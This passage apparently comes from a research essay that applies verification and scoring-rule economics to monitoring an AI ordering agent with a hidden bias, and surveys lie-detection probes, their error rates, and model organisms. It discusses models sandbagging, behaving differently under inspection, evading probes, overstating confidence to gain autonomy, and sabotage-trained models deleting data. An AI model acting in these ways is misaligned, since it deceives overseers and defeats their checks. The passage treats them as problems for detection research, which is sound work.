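Ball and Kattwinkel apply the reduced form to a seller who can imperfectly check which customer group a buyer belongs to, as shops do when they ask for proof of student status. Each group values the product differently, and groups with similar valuations are harder to tell apart. A buyer who fails the check gets nothing and pays nothing. In the simplest case, Ball and Kattwinkel assume that a buyer with valuation $\theta$ passes as one with valuation $\theta'$ with probability $e^{-\lambda|\theta-\theta'|}$, where a higher $\lambda$ means a more precise test.

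The seller's choice depends on the *virtual value* of each type, which is the extra revenue from serving it:

$$\varphi(\theta)=\theta-\frac{1}{f(\theta)}\int_\theta^{\bar\theta}\alpha(\theta\mid x)\,f(x)\,dx.$$

Here $f$ describes how common each valuation is and $\bar\theta$ is the highest valuation. The seller can charge type $\theta$ up to $\theta$, but serving that type means giving discounts to buyers with higher valuations, who could otherwise pose as $\theta$ and pay less. The integral adds up those discounts, each weighted by the chance that the buyer would pass the test. Without verification, $\alpha$ is always 1 and the formula is Myerson's 1981 formula for auctions. With perfect verification, the discounts disappear and the virtual value is $\theta$ itself.

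For a product that costs nothing to make and valuations spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, the seller serves every buyer whose virtual value is positive. The formulas give these results, with $\lambda$ measured per $1,000:

| Precision $\lambda$ | Chance of passing as a buyer with a valuation $100 lower | Lowest valuation served | Price paid by a $1,000 buyer | Average revenue per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
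| 0 (no verification) | 100% | $500 | $500 | $250 |
| 1 | 90% | $433 | $567 | $272 |
| 4 | 67% | $238 | $762 | $341 |
| 10 | 37% | $100 | $900 | $415 |
| Perfect | 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $500 |

As the test improves, the result moves continuously from one price for everybody to *full surplus extraction*, in which each buyer pays exactly what the product is worth to them. A weak test therefore adds only a little revenue, 9% at $\lambda=1$. In the model of Caragiannis and colleagues, even a 1% chance of detection was enough to implement any rule. This seller needs a better test because buyers can walk away after failing it, so the most they can lose is the purchase. How precise a test needs to be depends on how much the principal can take away from an agent that fails it.

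### Evidence that turns up by chance

The agent may also have some say over which evidence appears. In 2023 work that Ball and Kattwinkel compare with their own, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman let the agent choose between several methods of producing evidence, each with uncertain results. They similarly find that an agent's choice of a less informative method can be replaced with a more informative one without changing what the principal can achieve.

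Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, show that a difference in how often evidence appears may be useless if agents can hide it. In their example, a plaintiff has suffered medium or high damages, and the court wants to award more for high ones. The plaintiff has a document that rules out low damages in 60% of medium cases but only 40% of high ones. A plaintiff with medium damages can claim high damages and, when they have the document, withhold it a third of the time. The court then sees the document in 40% of these false claims, the same rate as in true ones. Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception*. They prove that, if the court does not know the parties' preferences, it can give different awards in two situations only if nobody can use a perfect deception to disguise one as the other.

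If the document appeared in 40% of cases with medium damages and 60% of those with high damages, plaintiffs with medium damages could not produce it as often as those with high damages, because a document can be withheld but not forged. The court could then use the difference by letting the defendant, who knows the true damages, bet on whether the document will appear. Such bets also help when evidence could refute a lie but rarely turns up. If the chance of refutation is 10%, punishing only refuted lies might require a penalty ten times the gain from lying. Banerjee and Chen avoid such large penalties by having the parties forecast whether others will refute a claim. Their method needs at least two parties that know the truth, but the chain has only one agent that might know its own type.

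### Which assumptions hold for a model's internals

A principal that can read an agent's activations does not need the agent to show them. Ball and Kattwinkel briefly consider such tests, which the agent can neither skip nor fail on purpose, and show that these tests let a principal do more. If a reading of capability ruled out sandbagging, the chain could use the ideal caps even where bias rises with capability. It could also use evidence that is more common among overstockers, who would withhold it if they could.

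This advantage disappears if the agent can affect the reading. A model that recognised an inspection and computed something different during it would be like a student who can fail on purpose. The principal might be even worse off than with such a student, because the model could also raise its chance of passing, which none of these theories of testing allows. Training a model against a probe could have the same effect, even if the model never recognised an inspection.

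To use the formulas, the principal must also know the pass rates. An examiner can estimate them by testing people of known ability, but for an AI's preferences developers mostly have to rely on model organisms, which may be easier or harder to detect than models that acquired a preference by accident. Suppose the chain inspects a quarter of claims because it believes that inspections detect 80% of lies, when they actually detect 40%. If an undetected lie gains 1 and a detected lie loses 4, lying then gains 0.5 on average. The chain would have to inspect half of all claims to remove that gain, and if detection were below 20%, even inspecting all of them would not be enough. A cautious principal should therefore use the lowest detection rate it considers plausible. Repeating the same test may not help, since a probe that misses a model's bias because of how that model represents it will probably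 miss it again.

Deterrence also requires an agent that minds the penalty and acts on that. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work for outcomes they consistently chose, which is a reason to doubt that agents would. An overstocker might call itself neutral because training rewarded that answer, whatever the chain threatens. In that case, if the chain inspected a quarter of claims with 80% detection, it would catch a fifth of the overstockers and give the rest a cap of 1,000 units. To set the right cap for every agent, it would have to inspect them all, and could afford to pay only about $620 for each perfect inspection instead of $7,000.

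## Turning error rates into permissions

A probe returns a score, which doesn't settle whether an agent is biased. To turn scores into caps, the chain needs data on how often biased and neutral agents get each score, and on how common biased agents are. Published results often report a single number, which provides neither.

### What a high AUROC leaves open

*Recall* is the share of bad cases that score above a probe's threshold, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC (the AUC described earlier), the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves strict limits on false positives to future work.

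A high AUROC can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, put them under pressure, and had an AI judge compare each agent's report with the record of its actions. They then ran the transcripts through a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations to detect false claims. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught all 37 transcripts that contained false claims. At 2% it caught 56.8% of them, and at 1% only 18.9%.

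A little arithmetic shows why this is possible. Suppose that at some threshold the false positive rate is $f$ and recall is $r$. Every good case above the threshold then outranks every bad case below it, so at least a share $f(1-r)$ of all pairs are in the wrong order. Therefore

$$f(1-r)\le 1-\text{AUROC}.$$

If the AUROC is 0.979, recall must be at least 58% at a false positive rate of 5%, but it could be zero at a false positive rate of 2.1% or less.

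Gao (2026) reports such a case in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The probe was meant to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Probes do worse on data unlike their training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes tested on such data had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72, and recall between 2% and 8% at a 1% false positive rate.

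Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can be a mistake. Gao retrained a refusal-prediction probe to perform well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made recall much worse.

The false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per check or per task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm per check and checks a harmless task ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, provided the errors are independent. The false positive rates in *AgentDecept* are per turn, while recall is per transcript, and transcripts average 16 turns. With independent errors, 2% per turn would mean false alarms in 28% of harmless transcripts. The inequality above allows at most 4.9% at that recall, so the false alarms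 must cluster in a few transcripts. A chain that sets one cap per agent needs both rates measured per agent.

### What a flag implies

Suppose that 5% of agents are overstockers and that a probe has 94% recall and a 3% false positive rate. *Telling FIBS* reports these figures for distinguishing false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. Among 1,000 agents, the probe flags 47 of the 50 overstockers and about 28 of the 950 neutral agents, so a flagged agent is an overstocker with probability 0.62. That probability would be 0.24 if 1% of agents were overstockers, and 0.03 if 0.1% were.

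*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were true was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9% when all of them were difficult. The share should be closer to 3.9% in a chain whose neutral agents often have good reasons to place large orders.

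### What a noisy test is worth

After a test, the chain faces the same problem as before it, but with different odds. Let $B$ be $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$ before the test and $B_s$ its value after result $s$. By the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues, the best cap is then $1-\sqrt{B_s}$ and the expected loss is

$$B_s-\tfrac23B_s^{3/2}-\tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[b^3\mid s].$$

The next step is to average this over the possible results. The first and last terms average out to their values before the test, because a test only sorts the same agents into groups. The middle term is the only one that changes, so the test reduces the chain's loss by

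$$V_{\text{test}}=\tfrac23\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[B_s^{3/2}\big]-B^{3/2}\Big).$$

This formula follows from theirs but does not appear in their paper. It is never negative, because $x^{3/2}$ curves upwards, and it is zero if no result changes $B_s$. With a perfect test, $B_s$ equals $b^2$ and the formula gives the value of perfect verification found earlier.

In the running case, the bias is 0 or 0.4 with even odds, and $B=0.08$. A test with 90% recall and 10% false positives flags half of all agents. $B_s$ is $0.9\times0.16=0.144$ for a flagged agent and $0.1\times0.16=0.016$ for an unflagged one. The test is worth $380 a week, about 61% of the $620 value of perfect knowledge. The table compares this test with the more accurate one at two base rates.

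| Share of overstockers | Recall / false positives | Cap without test | Cap if flagged | Cap if not flagged | Weekly value | Share of perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% / 10% | 717 | 621 | 874 | $380 | 61% |
| 50% | 94% / 3% | 717 | 606 | 903 | $496 | 79% |
| 5% | 90% / 10% | 911 | 773 | 970 | $63 | 38% |
| 5% | 94% / 3% | 911 | 684 | 977 | $111 | 67% |

When overstockers are rare, a flag should lower the cap by less than proof of bias would. The chain would hold a known overstocker to 600 units, but a cap of 684 is better for a flagged agent that has a 38% chance of being neutral. Even with the better test, a clean result leaves enough doubt that the cap stays a little below 1,000.

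These values assume that the chain simply applies the result, without the penalties for false claims that might make the same test worth more.

### Where to put the threshold

Ball and Kattwinkel's ordering often cannot rank two thresholds on a probe, just as it cannot rank an easy test against a hard one, so the chain has to compare the thresholds' values. Suppose the chain had a probe for overstocking with the three pairs of rates from *AgentDecept*, counted per agent, and that 5% of agents were overstockers. The strictest threshold would give 10% of the value of perfect knowledge, the middle one 36% and the loosest 63%.

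The loosest threshold does best even though nearly half of its flags are false. Under it, the chain caps flagged agents at 714 units and the rest at 1,000. Each false alarm then costs the chain about $780 a week, while each overstocker it catches saves about $3,800. If the chain responded more harshly, by taking flagged agents off the job and ordering a fixed 500 units itself, then at all three thresholds it would lose more from false alarms than it gained from catching overstockers.

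The chain could also use all three thresholds at once and set four caps, one for each range of scores. In this example, that raises the share of perfect value only from 63% to 65%. It also gives the highest scores a looser cap than the next range down, which is more likely to result from having only 37 cases than from a property of the probe.

### When the published rates do not hold

The earlier argument that a free signal never hurts a committed principal assumes that the principal knows the signal's error rates. Suppose the chain sets caps of 684 and 977 because it believes the probe's recall is 94%. If recall is actually below about 33%, the chain would do better ignoring the probe and giving every agent a cap of 911. If the probe flags only 3% of overstockers, the same share as of neutral agents, trusting it costs the chain $54 a week.

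Recall measured on model organisms could fall that far in deployment. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In one of their tools, a second model describes the activations in words, and an AI investigator tries to guess the quirk from the description. The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time with models trained on the quirk directly, but 16.3% of the time with models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. If the recall of the chain's probe fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 94% to 37%, and the caps of 684 and 977 would gain $8 a week instead of $111.

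*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests why model organisms may be too easy a test. Training a model on one narrow subject changes its activations so strongly that researchers can identify the subject from them even when the model is processing unrelated text. A preference that arose by accident during broad training would probably leave a fainter trace.

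*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises the more basic problem that the labels may be wrong. A model trained to give false answers to users named Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Training a belief into a model doesn't solve this problem, because researchers still have to establish that the model holds the belief. By the same argument, a model trained to overstock in certain situations might have learned to respond to a trigger instead of to prefer full shelves, and a probe that detects the trigger could miss such a preference.

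Results also vary widely between targets. The standard deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues used as a baseline had an AUC of 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374, worse than chance, on another. In *Telling FIBS*, AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997 across eight model organisms with different hidden goals.

As with inspections, it makes sense to assume the lowest plausible detection rate. For a recall of 33%, the right caps are 758 for flagged agents and 925 for the others. Compared with caps of 684 and 977, these cost about $22 a week if recall is actually 94% and gain about $22 a week if it is 33%.

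A test with high recall is worth little if its false positive rate is nearly as high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the success rate of an attack meant to provoke harmful output means little for unsafe models without the rate for safe ones. If both are 90%, a failed attack is no evidence of which kind of model the tester faced. Likewise, a bias test with 90% recall and an 85% false positive rate is worth about $3 a week to the chain at even odds. When the two rates are equal, every result leaves $B_s$ equal to $B$ and the test is worth nothing. The probe behind the 94% figure had equal rates in one condition, where it flagged 2% of false denials and 2% of true ones.

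### Several probes with the same blind spot

How much a second probe helps depends on how much its errors overlap with the first one's. With even odds and probes that each have 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, adding a second probe would raise the share of perfect value from 61% to 77% if their errors were independent. If the second probe always repeated the first one's errors, the share would stay at 61%.

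*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far nine AI judges' errors overlap. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\phi=0.39$. The number of independent judges that $k$ such judges are worth is roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi},$$

which for nine judges is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These judges read text, but probes trained on the same examples and activations have at least as much reason to fail together. If the chain's two probes had an error correlation of 0.39, among overstockers and neutral agents alike, the share of perfect value would be 70%.

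A correlation measured on known cases may also be misleading. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes judges that fail mainly on one vulnerable subgroup of cases. The average correlation between their errors falls, which makes them look more independent, while wrong majorities become more common. Natural overstockers could be such a subgroup for probes that developers tested only on model organisms.

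### How many known cases certification takes

To certify a false positive rate, a developer needs cases that it knows to be good. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below $f$, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

The formula gives 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also derives the figure of 2,995 for detectors of AI-written text. Drug-safety specialists use a shortcut that *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of 3. If none of $n$ patients had a side effect, its rate is probably below $3/n$. The falsification test in *AgentDecept* had 295 negative transcripts, four too few to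 certify a rate of 1% even with no errors.

These are minimums because they allow no false alarms. If one false alarm is allowed, certifying a 1% rate takes 473 cases, and certifying 0.1% takes about 4,740. A good probe can also fail certification by bad luck, since one with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a false alarm.

The cases must also be independent and resemble those in deployment. Gao tried to set a threshold for a web agent, but the 2,237 scored steps in the test data included only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks for calibration. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29. The experiment with planted instructions had enough calibration cases, but thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks.

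A developer could collect thousands of harmless examples to test a monitor that checks individual orders. A test of an agent's bias instead needs agents whose bias is known, and many transcripts from one agent still count as one example. Recall is harder to certify than the false positive rate because agents known to be biased are even scarcer than agents known to be unbiased. If a developer built eight independent model organisms that overstock and its probe caught all eight, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the probe's recall is above about 69% for model organisms of that kind.

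## Reading what the agent believes

Researchers have put far more work into detecting lies than into detecting preferences, because they can produce false statements by the thousand but have few agents with a known bias. A reading of the agent's beliefs would still help the hardware chain. Smith and colleagues write that any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions help to predict the third. If the agent orders 700 units when demand is 500, learning what demand it expected would show whether it is biased or misinformed.

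### Grounds for saying that a model believes something

Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model that repeats an outdated price it believes is current is not lying. *Telling FIBS* counts a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds. The first is evidence in the context, the text that the model is working from. If a supplier's message says that 300 drills are in stock and the agent tells the chain there are none, researchers can spot the falsehood from the transcript alone. The second is what the model says without pressure. For example, an agent might forecast demand of 700 units when its instructions say that high forecasts earn a higher limit. If it reliably forecasts 500 once researchers delete that sentence, they conclude that it believed 500 in the first case too. The third is training that instilled the belief,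 for example because the model could only have learned to predict its training text well by treating the statement as true.

Falsehoods that contradict their context are the easiest to collect, because the label is the same for every competent model. Under the other two conditions, whether a sentence is a lie can depend on which model produced it.

Those two conditions can also mislead, because deleting or adding a sentence may change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of the claim, but it gave up less plausible roles almost as soon as they told it to stop. They infer that the original instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was not lying.

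Training may give a model a memorised denial instead of a belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 new ones whose written reasoning reveals the belief. One of these treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée", a choice that a memorised denial would not explain.

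### How researchers build a lie probe

To train a linear probe, researchers record a model's activations $h$ on labelled transcripts, at chosen layers and words, and look for weights $w$ and a constant $c$ that make

$$\Pr(\text{falsehood}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}}$$

high for the falsehoods and low for the honest answers. The probes in *Telling FIBS* range from this simple kind to small neural networks, and they read six layers over the last question and answer. Before taking a reading, the researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's reply, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The difference between the two scores leaves out whatever the topic contributes to both.

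The researchers trained these probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a data set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. Nineteen families, with 76% of the transcripts, take conversations from existing data sets and add a question about whether the model answered accurately. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or dishonest, so a probe cannot succeed just by learning that "Yes" is the honest reply. Another 18% come mainly from models that wrote their own falsehoods, in deception games or under instructions, pressure or a disreputable persona. The rest cover special cases such as misreported tool results. Checks by a stronger model suggest that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Most of the transcripts are artificial, and only 5.5% contain reasoning. Even so, adding transcripts kept improving the probes' detection of agents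 that were secretly pursuing a second task, up to the full data set.

Nearly all the training falsehoods contradict their context or a well-known fact, yet the probes also detected lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript. In one test, the researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to push it towards another answer. In another, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions falsely on some attempts and truthfully on others. Every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the political answers for all but the smallest model. On the hinted questions, the best probes were close to perfect for all but the smallest Qwen model, and so was a much simpler measure, the probability that the model assigned to admitting that the hint had changed its answer. A firm that rents a model may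 be able to get such probabilities even when it cannot see the activations.

### What else a probe may be tracking

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may only happen to coincide with lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters who would deny the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They checked the resulting 8,916 responses by hand. They call an answer a lie if it contradicts the model's *default belief*, which is what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie.

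Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have achieved this by detecting instructions to play a character, which came before every false answer and no true one. When the researchers put both answers after the same character's instructions, several probes did much worse. Some fell below 0.5, meaning they tended to score the falsehood as more honest than the truth.

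To see what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which the true answer lacks something that usually goes with truth:

- *Likelihood.* A model is normally more likely to give a true answer than a false one. Here, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer more likely.
- *Persona belief.* The instructions describe a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but they do not tell the model to say so.
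- *Compliance.* The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)" with "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier designs and a new one.

| What the probe learned from | Characters, different instructions | Characters, same instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
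| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 true and false replies, in pairs with the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe's mix of facts and forced errors | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

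Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and all but one failed the compliance test. Failing it matters for the hardware chain because an agent that lies about demand would normally still give its forecast in the format the chain asked for.

The new probe is an ordinary linear one that works better because of its training data. It learns from simple facts about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, some of them negated, and from questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. On those questions, the false answer is the obedient one and has more than 99% of the probability, so the probe can't fit them by tracking obedience or likelihood instead of truth. Perfect scores on two of the tests are therefore unsurprising. The results with characters are better evidence because the training data contained no characters, and the new probe still scored at least 0.90 on all three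 models. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

### Whose belief counts when a model plays a role

Von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against the assistant's default belief because a falsehood can harm the user whatever the model's reason for stating it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines a separate question, whether a model in character still holds that belief. It uses truth probes, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training a Llama model on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure, such as Darwin, raised the score of the figure's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. A deeper form of character training raised it by 0.12.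 The largest increase was 0.28, for falsehoods that denied atrocities or praised those responsible. It came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

After the deeper character training, the model's truth scores had moved less than half as far as the misaligned model's, but it stood by its false claims 62% of the time when challenged, against 56% for the misaligned model. The two models are about equally convinced if belief means a disposition to defend a claim and reason from it, but not if it means an internal representation.

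A model's beliefs, like its preferences, may depend on its instructions. In *Telling FIBS*, a model pursued a hidden goal only for enterprise customers. When it denied the goal to free users, it showed almost no sign of lying. The chain should therefore ask the developer to run any probe with the chain's own instructions in place.

### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues, who found that specialised probes did better than a single general one, also examined why probes vary in performance. They trained 2,000 probes by showing a model the same facts after an honest instruction and after a dishonest one. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation, while the choice of facts and layer explained less than 3% each. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery. On artificial examples, the matching probe beat the general one for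 12 of the 16 kinds but ranked among the best three for only 8. Choosing a probe to match the kind of deception is therefore usually better than using a general one, but it often doesn't select the best probe available.

Their probes were linear and trained on about 200 facts at a time. The results in *Telling FIBS* suggest that larger probes and much broader data can handle a wider range of cases. But some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) points out in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, and neither approach solves this problem. An agent might truthfully tell the chain that demand once reached 700 units to make it expect another such week. *Telling FIBS* does not try to detect such statements.

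Another approach needs no labelled lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) first computes a *persona direction*, a model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles minus its average when it plays honest ones. Its *knowledge direction* compares questions whose answers the model knows with questions that nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The paper tests both directions on honest and dishonest replies of "I do not know the answer." to hazardous questions.

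Because the lies and the honest denials use identical words, a detector that relies on wording cannot tell them apart. On Llama, the main persona directions had AUROCs of about 0.72, within the range that random directions reached. The knowledge direction had AUROCs of 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, both above that range. It was barely above the range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, where the researchers had only 34 lies to test. Even the higher scores are inconclusive, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and the direction may have responded to the subject of the question rather than to the lie.

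### Doubts about belief itself

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) warned of such confounds in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their probes classified scientific statements with about 82% accuracy. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to about 40%, worse than guessing. Later researchers, including von Klinski and colleagues, addressed that failure by training on negations. But Levinstein and Herrmann also object that researchers can train only on statements they know how to label, and among those, "true" hardly differs from "true and commonly believed". New training data can separate truth from one such stand-in at a time, but nobody can show that no others remain.

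A probe could be accurate without revealing a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts share prices by reversing whatever an uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The predictions are excellent, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares based on his own. A probe may similarly extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore count a pattern of activations as a belief only if it carries information about what is true, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds that the same representation should work across subjects.

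Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering its activations and watching what it does. Sturgeon and colleagues cite an experiment in which pushing activations along a truth direction made models more truthful. Al Zami and colleagues pushed a model along a persona direction and cut its rate of disclosing an unfavourable fact from 0.48 to 0.20, although the push may have worked by making it talk like the deceptive characters. Writing "allée" is a different kind of evidence, because the model acts on the belief in a task where it has no reason to hide it.

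Cooney and colleagues point out that testing probes is still circular, because researchers must detect a model organism's real belief by other means to prove that it is lying. They can therefore test probes only on lies that are already detectable. On instructed lies, the probes and a similar classifier had a typical balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On Cooney and colleagues' 13 model organisms, this fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

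The FIBS probes later did much better on organisms from the same collection. That supports what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, in which a lie detector is one of several tools in an audit. Their strong hope is to make claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with at least 95% confidence. If there is an even chance that a model is lying, a clean result from a probe with 94% recall and a 3% false positive rate would give only 94% confidence that it isn't, even if those rates held for the model in question.

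### Eliciting a forecast without looking inside

The chain can avoid most of these difficulties when it wants to know what its agent expects demand to be, because it later finds out what demand was. A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster according to its forecast and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if the forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true belief. Suppose the agent reports a probability $r$ that demand will exceed 600 units, and earns

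$$100\,\big(1-(r-\omega)^2\big)$$

points, where $\omega$ is 1 if demand does exceed 600 and 0 if it does not. This is a version of the Brier score, which dates from 1950. If the agent's true belief is $p$, it expects

$$100\,\big(1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2\big)$$

points, which is highest when $r=p$. An agent that believes the probability is 0.3 and says so gets 51 points if demand exceeds 600 and 91 if not, or 79 on average. If it reports 0.6, it expects only 70. The points can be a training reward, in which case the rule favours accurate reports whether or not the model cares about points.

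The rule stops working if the report also affects something else the agent wants. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study agents that gain autonomy by reporting confidence above a threshold. Suppose the chain raises the agent's cap whenever it reports at least 0.6, and that the higher cap is worth 16 points to the agent. If its true belief is 0.3, it loses only $100\times0.3^2=9$ points by reporting 0.6, so it will overstate. By the same formula, it reports 0.6 whenever its true belief is between 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying the rule's points by 100 narrows that range to between 0.56 and 0.6 but doesn't close it. Detecting overstatement is also slow. By their bound, 67 forecasts are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.3 with at most a 5% chance of either kind of error, which would take 67 weeks because the chain gets one forecast a week. The chain would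 do better to keep the forecast from affecting the cap at all.

Even then, the chain has to know something about the agent's preferences to interpret the forecast. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that a single report is compatible with infinitely many combinations of belief and preference. Attitudes to risk are one reason, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains. A report of 0.5 earns 75 points whatever happens, so a cautious agent will shade its forecast towards 0.5. If it valued points by their square root, a belief of 0.3 would become a report of about 0.35. The chain could correct for this if it knew exactly how the agent valued points. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) deals with agents that have a stake in the event itself. If points were worth twice as much to the agent in weeks of high demand, its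 best report would be

$$\frac{2p}{2p+(1-p)},$$

or 0.46 for a belief of 0.3. The chain could not tell it from an agent with no such stake and a belief of 0.46.

A scoring rule cannot elicit the agent's bias. The chain eventually learns the actual demand, but no later event shows whether the agent wanted full shelves. A neutral agent and an overstocker that see the same data and care equally about points will both report 0.3. The chain could ask the agent to predict its own orders and score that prediction, but an overstocker could get a perfect score by predicting a neutral agent's orders and then placing them.

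## Reading what the agent wants

Researchers train a probe for lies on statements they can label true or false, such as "Demand will be 500". They can't label goals this way, because "Order more than the shops will sell" is neither true nor false. A network might also represent that goal in much the same way whether it is pursuing it, warning against it or describing another firm's agent. Researchers could instead label sentences about the agent, such as "this agent aims to overstock", but to label them correctly they would already have to know what the agent wants.

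A goal also covers situations that have not come up yet. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including some it did not meet in training. No single order or activation can establish that. Some goals also show only in narrow settings. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, and these versions did so during the company's internal use but generally not elsewhere.

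### One order, two explanations

An order depends on both what the agent expects and what it wants. Suppose the hardware chain's agent expects demand of either 200 or 600 units and has a bias of either 0 or 400. With no limit, it orders its expected demand plus its bias.

| | Expects demand of 200 | Expects demand of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | orders 200 | orders 600 |
| Overstocker | orders 600 | orders 1,000 |

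Either type of agent could order 600 units, but the right cap is 1,000 units for one type and 600 for the other. The chain could tell them apart if it knew how much demand the agent expected, because the bias is the order minus the expected demand. If the chain asked for a forecast, an overstocker that expects demand of 200 could say 600 to make its order look neutral, but a reliable lie detector would expose the lie.

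Any steady error in reading the belief shifts the estimated bias by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the reading is 100 units too low every week, the bias looks 100 units too high, and more weeks of data do not correct it. The subtraction also recovers only the bias that the agent acts on, so an agent that wants to overstock but refrains from doing so would look neutral even if the chain read its belief perfectly.

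### Fitting preferences to choices

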